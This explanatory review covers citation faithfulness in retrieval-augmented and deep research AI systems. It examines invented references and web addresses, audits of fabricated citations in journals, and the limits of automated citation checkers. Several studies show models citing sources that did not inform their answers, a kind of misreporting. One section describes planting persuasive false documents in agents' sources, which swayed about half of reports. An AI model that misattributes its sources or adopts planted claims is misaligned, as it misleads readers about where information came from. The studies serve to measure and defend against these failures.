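A cited source can support a sentence without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced it. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes this down, and then cites a retrieved page that confirms it. The citation is correct but unfaithful. If the model instead cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both unfaithful and a quotation error.

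Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a model trained to give answers with citations. They asked it questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia, and picked a short phrase from each answer that the model had given a citation for. They then added the phrase to a passage that had not been its source and asked again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

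The abstract's highest figure, "up to 57% of the citations", is easy to misread. It measures how often a planted phrase misled a model, and the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower. The method also encouraged unfaithful citation, since the standard instructions for Command R+ make it write an answer without citations before a version with them.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control showed that a raw count of citations can be meaningless for passages the model already cites, because it may keep citing them anyway. When the researchers planted words from the answer in relevant but uncited passages, their baseline model cited those passages 9% to 15% of the time on questions based on Wikipedia and 3% of the time on web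 text. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers were no more faithful.

These tests show that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found a similar shortcut inside one small model, whose decisions to cite relied heavily on matching names. But these results don't show that the answer itself came from memory.

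Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested that more directly by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model that gave the changed fact had used the passages, and one that gave the original had used its memory. In six small models, 1% to 16% of the classifiable claims came from memory. In the four largest, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation anyway.

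The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For one model it was 5% when the date was wrong by two to five years and 16% when it was wrong by more than a century. A model might normally rely on a passage but fall back on memory when the passage looks absurd, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. That figure may not hold for the much larger models in commercial products.

A model that writes a claim from memory and then searches for a source resembles an author who writes from general knowledge and then looks for a paper to cite, as many authors seem to do late in a project. Both may pick a source because its title or a few of its words fit. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) points to another similarity. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a model may have seen only a paper's abstract or title in training and may fill in the rest. But an author can usually say where the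 claim first came from, and a colleague can check that source too. A claim from a model's memory may draw on thousands of texts that the user can't look up.

Something like this may have happened in AI-Q. In one report, the orchestrator wrote a sentence about what Japanese consumers would pay for safer food, and its notes did not support parts of that sentence. Hirsch and colleagues therefore labelled it a hallucination. But some of the unsupported points were in the article the sentence cited, which suggests that the model already had information about the subject. A medical auditor who checked the sentence against the article might have found less wrong with it than Hirsch and colleagues did.

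## How do invented references differ from misquotation, and do they spread?

An invented reference names a work or web address that never existed, so a search can often expose it without anyone reading a source. These references are still far rarer in published papers than misquotations, but their number has grown quickly since 2024. There is good evidence that they get through peer review, but little that other authors copy them. Nobody seems to have traced one from a published paper into an AI report.

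### Why a model can cite a paper that never existed

A language model writes a reference as it writes any other text, by producing likely words one after another. Xu and colleagues explain that a model asked for references may not look anything up. It can combine real authors' names, a plausible title and a well-known journal. The result looks right because references follow a fixed format. One paper at a leading AI conference in 2025 cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, but no database has a record of it.

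The same team prompted 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% had a title that matched no real work. The share rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. References to famous papers came up repeatedly and were usually genuine. This is what we would expect if models memorize references to papers that thousands of others mention and guess at the rest.

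All these models are more than a year old, and the rates don't apply to deep research systems, which start from pages that a search engine has found. Turning on web search made no consistent difference in this test, but the researchers accessed the models through another company's service, which they concede may not have activated the models' full search tools.

The rates also depend on what counts as invented. Xu and colleagues failed any reference whose title was less than 90% similar to a real one, so a badly garbled reference to a genuine paper could count as a fabrication. GPT-5 failed this test on 51% of its references. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) report that they could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a reference outright, although its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers.

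Checking that a work exists is easier than checking a quotation, but it requires searching a real database rather than asking a model. When Xu and colleagues asked the 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them invalid, the models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Web addresses with no archive record

Deep research systems mostly cite web pages, and they sometimes give addresses that do not open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* checked the addresses in answers that ten models and products had given to the 100 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench*. If a page did not open, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy meant that the page had once existed, and if there was no copy from any date, they classed the address as hallucinated.

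| Model or product | Addresses | Did not open | No archive record | Archived but now dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |

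Across all ten, 3% to 13% of addresses had no archive record. The paper calls this a conservative lower bound, but that seems wrong because real pages that the archive never saved also count as hallucinated, so the true rates could be lower.

The paper also concludes that deep research agents invent a larger share of their addresses than ordinary models with search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But it tested only two agents, and the higher rate comes from Google's, which supplied 73% of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. The researchers suggest that an agent may combine parts of addresses it has encountered, and that OpenAI's may be restricted to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system.

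Four OpenAI models together had about 109 dead links, none of which was in the archive. The researchers take this as a sign that the models made up the addresses instead of retrieving them. But the archive may hold some of these pages under slightly different addresses. Bienz and colleagues found a reference whose address ended in a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. If OpenAI's models add such tags, searching the archive for the tagged address could miss a saved copy of the page.

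A larger test checked 168,021 web addresses from three newer models across 32 academic fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. But the researchers took these addresses from the search tools' records, not from the finished answers. A model can't invent a page that its search tool returned, so most of the dead links probably point to pages that had moved or disappeared.

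The researchers then gave the three newer models a tool called urlhealth, which tests whether an address works and searches the archive if it doesn't. The models could check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

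These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of addresses the tool could not classify, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified addresses from the earlier test in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1% to 2% of all links would be dead, so the improvement would still be large. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

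However, urlhealth doesn't check whether a page supports the claim, and the audit by Onweller and colleagues showed that a working link is little guarantee of that. A model could pass the check by replacing a dead link with any working page on the subject, which would turn an obvious fault into a quotation error.

### How many have reached published papers?

In May 2026 a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published an audit in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to CIDRAP, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, up to mid-February.

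Of the affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. CIDRAP's article misreports this as "91% of 2,564 papers", a small error of the kind that medical auditors look for. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist, though each fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. According to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, whose researchers took part in the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

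The same month, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that there were 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone in four collections of papers. The two results seem incompatible at first.

| | Topaz's team | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million in PubMed Central | 2.5 million in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central |
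| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2020 to August 2025, projected to December |
| References checked | those with a PubMed identifier | academic references in general |
| What counts as invented | a particular reference missing from every database searched | the rise in unmatched references above the level before AI writing tools |
| Result | 4,046 in just over three years | 146,932 in 2025 |

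Zhao and colleagues covered more kinds of literature, including preprints (papers posted before peer review), but this explains only part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, they estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, or 0.27% of all references that month. That is twice the number Topaz's team found there in three years. In late 2025, Topaz's team found about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers. The average paper had 39 references they could check, so about 0.013% were invented, roughly a twentieth of Zhao's estimate for similar papers.

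The biggest reason may be the requirement for a PubMed identifier. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the audit checked 97.1 million of 125.6 million references and left out those without an identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if someone or something had attached another paper's identifier to it. We would expect most invented references to be among the 28.5 million excluded. Topaz's team estimated that 91% of its detections were right, but did not estimate how many fabrications it missed.

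Zhao and colleagues instead searched for every title in several databases, then in Google Scholar, and measured the share they could not match. This share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they attribute the earlier level to typing errors, obscure sources and software faults, and any increase above it to AI. Their method can't identify which references are fake. They also assume that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022, which might not be true if databases are slow to add recent work.

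Some independent evidence supports the assumption. Within arXiv, a collection of preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, unmatched references were more common in subfields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The steepest rise in unmatched references also began in mid-2024, when Topaz's team saw its sharpest increase. But neither audit can show how a particular reference came about. Topaz's team says other possible causes include deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

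The Topaz count is best read as a minimum, and the Zhao estimate as a plausible but much less certain total. Medical auditors find major errors in about 8% of quotations, roughly thirty times even the higher rate of invented references, 0.27%. A reader of a medical paper is therefore still much more likely to find a real source that doesn't support the claim than an invented one.

### When the audit invents the fabrications

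In January 2026 Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. He rechecked the work after a reader's question and withdrew the figure in November. The new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), finds 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

The first audit had extracted references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. The software then read an identifier and the text after it as one long identifier, failed to find it and recorded the reference as a hallucination. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. For the new audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files.

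Of the 939 citations that the first audit labelled as phantoms, the new audit automatically matched 652 to the correct work. Another 208 did not match any reference in the papers and were probably pieces of tables or captions. None of the 939 was a fabrication. The first audit also missed all 13 real fabrications, nine of which were in papers it had failed to read.

Rare faults are hard to count because an audit's own mistakes can outnumber them, even when its error rate is small. Suppose 14 of 10,000 references are invented, and an audit catches them all but also misreads 1% of the genuine ones and flags those too. It will flag about 114 references, of which only 14, or 12%, are fake. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they checked 2.2 million citations in papers from eight computer science conferences. Their software flagged 2,530, and sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing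 them by hand. More than half were genuine, and another fifth were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739, or 29%, were invalid: 603 untraceable works and 136 real works with serious errors in the reference.

İlter's correction doesn't refute the estimate by Zhao and colleagues, because they subtract the earlier rate, which cancels out software faults that stay constant over time. Their figure for arXiv in August 2025 was 0.39%, less than three times İlter's. His confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% excludes their figure, but it treats the references as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. A sample of 50 papers is too small to settle the disagreement.

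Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter found were chimeric references, which combine parts of real ones. One gave the correct arXiv number for the well-known paper "Self-Refine" but added "with GPT-4" to the title and invented the list of authors. Anyone who followed the number would find a real paper on the right subject. Comparing authors automatically exposed only two of the nine. Checking whether a reference exists is therefore easy only when it is wholly invented. İlter was the only person making the final judgments, with help from an AI model, and a second reviewer might have classified some cases differently.

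Untraceable references also predate AI writing tools. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers at the conferences Xu and colleagues studied had an invalid reference. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some of the older references may be to internal reports that outsiders can't find. At four conferences on high-performance computing, Bienz and colleagues found no untraceable references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers, although their count includes real papers with reworded titles. None of the 2025 papers acknowledged using AI to generate citations.

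### Does the literature feed invented references back to AI?

Several papers warn of a loop in which AI invents a reference, authors publish it, databases list it, and other authors or AI systems pick it up. Researchers have observed parts of this loop but only inferred the rest.

| Step | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references survive review | Most unmatched references in preprints remain in the published paper | That AI produced any particular one |
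| Databases list them | Google Scholar has more entries for works known only from citations | That AI invented most of these works |
| Other authors copy them | Authors copy wrong titles for real papers | That they copy invented references in the same way |
| AI systems repeat them | Research agents adopt false claims from planted documents | That AI reports cite invented references found in the literature |

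There is strong evidence that invented references pass from preprints into published papers. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the suspected inventions were still there. Reviewers and editors had evidently not searched for them, which fits the survey in which most reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references.

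Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it can't find the work itself. Zhao and colleagues found a steep increase since 2024 in unmatched references that already had such an entry. Authors trust the database. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents used its "Cite" button to prepare references. An author who searches for an invented title may find an official-looking record and take it as confirmation that the work exists.

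The increase also limits what audits can detect. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. An invented reference that had spread widely enough would therefore pass, so their method is least able to detect the references that would prove the loop exists.

The best example of copying involves a real paper, "AugMix" (2020). Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for it in 16 papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to that title. The error appears to come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. The case resembles the copied misprints in physics, except that here many people may have separately copied the error from one faulty database. An invented reference might spread the same way, but it would first have to appear in a database or a popular paper.

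The University of Eastern Finland reports that some of the citations found by Topaz's team "have already been cited in other articles and appear in systematic reviews". It gives no number, and the sentence could mean that authors copied the fake references or that they cited the papers containing them. İlter calls the question open. He points out that chimeric references would help answer it, because two authors are unlikely to independently invent the same false combination of title, authors and identifier.

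A reference that looks invented can also have a matching document online. Bienz and colleagues describe a 2025 conference paper that cited a work that did not exist at the place given. However, a text with exactly that title was on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. The text had empty figures and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The same profile later added 40 similar papers. We can't tell whether the document or the reference came first, but a search for the title would now find a match.

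The last step in the spread would be a return to AI systems. No audit has yet reported a confirmed case, so the argument rests on how models work. Developers train models on open-access papers, so Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn today's invented references. This is plausible for a reference that appears many times. A reference that appears once among millions may have little effect on a model, since models already struggle to recall genuine papers that few people cite. Systems that search the web could find an invented reference sooner, inside a real paper, and repeat it as a secondary quotation.

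### Retracted trials in systematic reviews

An invented reference cannot contribute data to a meta-analysis, which combines numerical results from several trials, because there is no trial report to take the numbers from. Fraudulent or badly flawed trials are more dangerous because they come with complete papers and data, and a reviewer can quote them accurately.

Xu, Fan and colleagues, in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured the damage. They identified 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included results from them. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials:

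| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| The effect reversed direction | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |

These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial. Small meta-analyses were the most fragile, and in 5% of the eligible meta-analyses every included study had been retracted. A total of 157 guideline documents used evidence from 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted.

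Careful checking would have prevented only some of this, because only 324 of the 847 reviews (38%) appeared after the first retraction of a trial they included. The study provides less evidence about paper mills, since just 172 of the trials (13%) had been linked to one. Its main results mostly reflect trials that journals retracted for other reasons, usually problems with their data.

### One misleading document in an agent's sources

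A deep research system faces the same problem as these reviewers when its search returns a false but convincing document. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* They chose a false conclusion for each of the 100 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* and generated documents supporting it, in the style of research papers, news stories, blogs or social media posts. After checks by software and people, they kept 5,933 documents and added them to the material that agents could retrieve, without publishing them on the web.

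The experiment covered two open-source research systems, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. No report adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. A report counted only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own.

The zero is not very surprising, since an agent is unlikely to reach a made-up conclusion by chance. The result with one document is more informative, because five models with web search had each examined every planted document separately and classified it as misleading. Agents could therefore have found the information needed to reject the documents, but they did not reliably use it while writing a long report. Similarly, the models that Zyskind tested made claims about papers and later rejected those claims in a separate check.

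A document's place in the search results made little difference. On average, agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the document was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. Timing mattered more. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the document was present from the start and 44.2% when it arrived during research, but much higher when it arrived just before the agent wrote its final report. Like the tests of AI-Q, this suggests that the last step of the process is a weak one.

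One convincing source was often enough to mislead these agents, and adding more documents with the same false conclusion did not consistently increase the effect. This differs from amplification, in which a claim gains authority as more papers repeat it.

Zhu and colleagues also tried two defences. One added instructions to verify evidence before relying on it, and the other had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Both reduced the number of false conclusions, but some remained even when the two were combined.

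The 54.7% is the risk of adopting a false conclusion after exposure to a persuasive document, and the experiment guaranteed that exposure. If one report in a hundred drew on a document this persuasive, about one report in 200 overall would contain a false conclusion because of it. Nobody knows how often agents encounter such documents on the open web. That rate probably varies widely between subjects and should be higher where paper mills are active or where a few retracted trials make up most of the evidence.

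## Can software reliably detect a misquoted source?

Software can't yet reliably detect a misquoted source. Current language models catch almost all the errors that researchers plant in test sentences if they are also given the right passage from the source. But software missed about half of the real errors in medical papers, and raised many false alarms, when it had to find the passage itself. It can still help people choose which quotations to check, especially in AI reports, where unsupported claims are more common than in journal articles.

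### Five steps

Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, quotes a speech by the journal editor Holden Thorp. He stated that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited paper's findings. Schneider links the figure to the 2025 review by Baethge and Jergas. To check Thorp's statement, software would have to:

1. isolate the claim that the source should support, which is the 17% and not Thorp's comment that such errors look sloppy
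2. obtain the full text of the review
3. find the passage that gives the error rate, 16.9%
4. judge whether the passage supports the claim (the number is right, but the audits covered only medical journals)
5. classify the error, which most auditors would probably call minor

Software first has to identify what a reference is meant to support, which is hard because the reference may cover only part of a sentence. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, describe a statement that cited a source only for its data on South China. GPT-4 Turbo treated the source as a reference for Greenland and Svalbard too, so it marked the statement as partly supported. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, reduce this problem by having a model rewrite the sentence first. The model removes anything the reference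 isn't there to support, makes "The study" the subject and joins the remaining claims with "and".

Sentences that cite several papers together are even harder to check. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had people annotate 3,063 citations for *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*. For 14%, the annotators could not tell what the author had taken from the source, often because the sentence cited several papers.

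Many sources are also behind paywalls. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tried to download 992 references automatically and obtained 86% of those in computer science but only 35% of those in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy online. Sometimes the software retrieved only the free first pages of a paper and then labelled the claim "Not Supported", when it should have warned that it could not read the source.

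Even with the full text, software can miss the relevant passage. The search method that Sarol and colleagues used picked 20 sentences for each citation but found only about half of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. The researchers also left out citations whose evidence was in a table, figure or supplementary file, which they describe as fairly common.

At the fourth step, models can be too lenient or too strict. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths happen before the age of six months. The abstract contained neither number, but the model accepted the claim because the abstract was about sudden infant death. In another of Zhang and Abernethy's examples, GPT-4 Turbo was too strict. It marked a statement as partly supported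 because the source did not mention copper, which the statement gave as an example of a catalyst.

People also find the last step difficult. In Sarol's study, the annotators were life sciences students, and even after practice their agreement on whether a citation was accurate and what was wrong with it reached a kappa of only 0.31. In He's study, three experts working on papers in their own field reached 0.75. If the human labels are unreliable, a checker's correct answer can be scored as an error.

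### Real errors and planted ones

The annotators in Sarol's 2024 study found errors in 39% of the citations, or 26% without the unclear ones. These rates may not be typical of medicine, because the researchers chose 100 highly cited papers and looked at articles that cited them more than once.

GPT-4 had the highest overall score on these citations, but it recognized only a few of the inaccurate ones. It accepted 90% of the accurate ones, and because most citations are accurate, a model can score well by approving nearly everything. A newer result has the same problem. Mocan and colleagues' tool matched a human annotator's verdict on 71% of 145 citations in eight manuscripts. But the annotator had marked 118 of the citations as supported, so a program that approved every one would have matched 81%.

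Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested newer models in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, presented at the Peer Review Congress in September 2025. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 69% of the time whether it received the whole cited article or only the five sentences that other software had ranked as most relevant. It found 55 of 220 errors (25%) with the whole article and 113 (51%) with the five sentences.

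Because the two methods had the same overall accuracy, the second must have raised more false alarms. If 37% of the test citations were wrong, as in the full set, the false alarm rate was about 6% for the first method and 21% for the second.

The researchers then ran the second method on another 2,898 citations and flagged 34% of them. They took this as confirmation that errors are common, but the method also flags 21% of correct citations and misses some errors, so 34% is not the error rate. Correcting for both problems gives an error rate of about 43%, but this falls to 35% if the method really flags 25% of correct citations.

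Mocan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model than the long-outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 100 citations from the same set. At its best setting, it was still right only 73% of the time with passages chosen by the annotators and 64% with passages chosen by software.

Software scores much higher when researchers write the errors themselves. Huang and colleagues trained small models on two sets of citations and measured the models' macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The best model scored 87% on claims that experts wrote for a test set, but only 51% on 222 real citations from science journals. Its F1 for the real citations that misrepresented their source was 24%.

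Other tests with planted errors gave even better results. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes an AI system that writes and checks scientific papers. In all three runs, its citation checker flagged every citation that the researchers had switched to the wrong paper, and it raised no false alarms on the unaltered ones. Samsonau reports that his tool, sciwrite-lint, caught 98.5% of planted errors. These results are encouraging, but an author who misreads a paper usually writes something plausible about the right subject, which is harder to detect than a reference to the wrong paper.

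### Which errors are hardest to identify?

*How Are Citations Wrong?* tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations. The models had to label each one as correct or choose one of nine types of error. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the models for seven of these types:

| Error | F1 |
|---|---|
| The source has nothing on the claim | 0.92–0.99 |
| Wrong number | 0.73–0.87 |
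| Odd wording in place of a standard term | 0.26–0.82 |
| Wrong name or detail | 0.39–0.55 |
| Claim broader than the source | 0.28–0.53 |
| Claim narrower than the source | 0.17–0.52 |
| Source supports only part of the claim | 0.19–0.43 |

The models scored low mostly because they chose the wrong type of error rather than missed the error. When the researchers scored only whether a model identified a citation as wrong, every model's macro F1 was above 91%. Some models did badly on citations with odd wording or wrong names because they silently corrected the mistake before judging the citation.

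This task was easier than checking a real paper because people had deliberately introduced the errors and the models received the relevant passage. Almost half of the wrong citations were of the easiest type to detect, where the source doesn't address the claim.

Real errors can be subtler. One paper in the study's collection of published mistakes justified holding three focus groups by citing research as recommending that number. The research had only counted how many groups other studies used, which ranged from 1 to 96. The researchers who did the count later found the same kind of mistake, treating a description as a recommendation, in about half of 205 articles that had cited their work. A checker that looks only for matching numbers and topics could easily miss this. Even when Sarol and colleagues gave their trained model the evidence that the annotators had chosen, its F1 score was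 only 0.57 for real citations that were relevant but inaccurate.

### Does the full text help?

Zhang and Abernethy gave GPT-4o different amounts of information about each source, for 250 statements from journal articles:

| Information about the source | Unsupported statements caught | Fully supported statements accepted as such |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 90% | 30% |
| Title and abstract | 92% | 14% |
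| Title, abstract and excerpts | 87% | 35% |
| Full PDF | 84% | 59% |

Given only a title, the model caught 90% of unsupported statements because it flagged most statements. With the full text, it caught no more errors but recognized more of the good citations.

Giving a model more of the source text doesn't always help it detect errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro found twice as many errors when given five selected sentences as when given the whole article. One model that Huang and colleagues tested on real citations had a macro F1 of 36% with the abstract, 38% with the abstract and ten selected sentences, and 35% with the complete paper.

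Searching a source's full text seems to help software check a citation only when the search finds enough of the right sentences. In a test by He and colleagues on 144 real citations from information science, trained classifiers did no better with ordinary searches of the full text than with the abstract alone, scoring an average macro F1 of 0.43 to 0.44. When a language model searched with the rewritten claim, the score rose to 0.55, the same as with evidence chosen by people.

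This also makes it reasonable to start with the abstract and open the full paper only when necessary. The system in *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) settled 67% of claims from the abstract. Overall, it was right on 86.7% of test claims, compared with 82.2% for the best model that used only abstracts. But the test had only 91 claims, so the gain is about four claims.

### How much is a warning worth?

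A checker's warnings are less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of major errors and also flags 10% of the quotations that have none. If *p* is the share of quotations with a major error, the share of warnings that are right is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

In medical papers, *p* is about 8%. For comparison, take an AI report in which 40% of claims lack support:

| Per 1,000 claims | Medical papers | AI report |
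|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 80 | 400 |
| Unsupported and flagged | 64 | 320 |
| Supported but flagged | 92 | 60 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 41% | 84% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are unsupported | 2% | 13% |

Most of the same checker's warnings are false alarms for medical papers but correct for the AI report. However, about one in eight of the AI report's unflagged claims still lacks support, a much higher share than in the medical papers.

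These assumptions are somewhat optimistic. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), model judges disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences in summaries, which are probably easier to check than citations. Gemini 1.5 Pro was estimated to catch 51% of errors, with a false alarm rate of 21%. At those rates, only a third of warnings would be correct if 17% of quotations contained an error of any kind, compared with 62% in the AI report.

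An editor therefore should not reject a paper or accuse its authors because of a warning. But even a checker whose warnings are usually wrong can save a lot of work. With the 80% and 10% rates, an article with 62 quotations would get about ten warnings, including four of its five major errors. An editor who checked ten quotations at random would find an average of 0.8 major errors.

The best time to run a checker on a journal article is before submission, because authors know their sources, can quickly dismiss false alarms, and can supply papers that the software can't download. The tool by Mocan and colleagues took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript. The system by He and colleagues costs about one cent per citation by their estimate, and they recommend using it for screening, with experts making the final decision.

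For journals, reducing false alarms matters more than catching every error. If the checker in the example caught all major errors, the share of its warnings about medical papers that were correct would rise only from 41% to 47%. If it still caught 80% of major errors but flagged only 2% of the other quotations, that share would be 78%.

An AI developer can use a less accurate checker, because a false alarm leads only to another search or the loss of a good sentence. Suppose a report has 100 claims, 40 of them unsupported, and the checker flags 32 of the unsupported claims and six of the good ones. Deleting every flagged claim would leave 62 claims, eight of them unsupported, and reduce the error rate from 40% to 13%.

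### Do the writer and the checker make the same mistakes?

That calculation assumes that the checker is as good at catching the writer's mistakes as anyone else's. If both are language models, they may misread a passage in the same way or have learned the same false claim. If this lowered the share of errors caught from 80% to 50%, the finished report would have an error rate of 27% instead of 13%.

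Shared mistakes also limit the value of extra checkers. A second checker as good as the first would reduce the error rate from 13% to about 3% if its mistakes were independent, but it would catch nothing new if it missed the same errors.

There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. A model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

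Choosing a checker from another company may therefore help less than people expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that extra judges help less than their number suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of grading model. The paper lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause, so some of these shared errors may have been reasonable verdicts.

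However, neither of these experiments tested citations. A model that answers an exam question from memory has nothing to check a false belief against, but a citation checker is given the source. Evidence from citation checking is more reassuring. *MMLongCite* (2025) compared a judge from OpenAI with one from Alibaba's Qwen family and found no pronounced tendency for the Qwen judge to favour Qwen models.

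In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two checkers from different families gave the same verdict on only 75% of 9,226 cited claims from AI reports. They can't have made all the same mistakes, so each could catch some that the other missed. They found almost the same share of claims supported, 51% and 52%, so neither was stricter overall than the other. The paper takes this as a sign of no systematic bias, but both checkers could have been too lenient.

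Models also differ in how they handle uncertainty. Sadeghi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was too cautious, marking a third of supported claims as having too little evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too confident, accepting a third of the claims whose abstracts did not contain enough evidence. Their system used GPT-5.4 to decide which claims needed the full text and GPT-4 to judge those claims. These differences are a better reason to combine models than the hope that models from different companies will make independent mistakes.

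Checking claims in a separate step may matter more than using a different model. The models that Zyskind tested rejected nearly all of their own wrong claims about papers when they checked them separately. The checker should also judge each claim only against the source, because it may otherwise accept a claim that matches what it learned in training. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a citation checker that is given one statement and the cited paper and told to use nothing else. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of writer and checker against correct answers, which would show whether that checker misses that writer's mistakes.

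### Use by publishers and AI companies

Publishers already use software to screen references, but mostly for faults other than misquotation. In May 2026 Samsonau compared the available tools, including the STM Integrity Hub, which publishers share, and Springer Nature's checker for irrelevant references. According to his comparison, the publishers' tools check whether references exist and whether journals have retracted them, but not whether they support the claims that cite them. He lists commercial services such as scite.ai and GPTZero as checking for that support.

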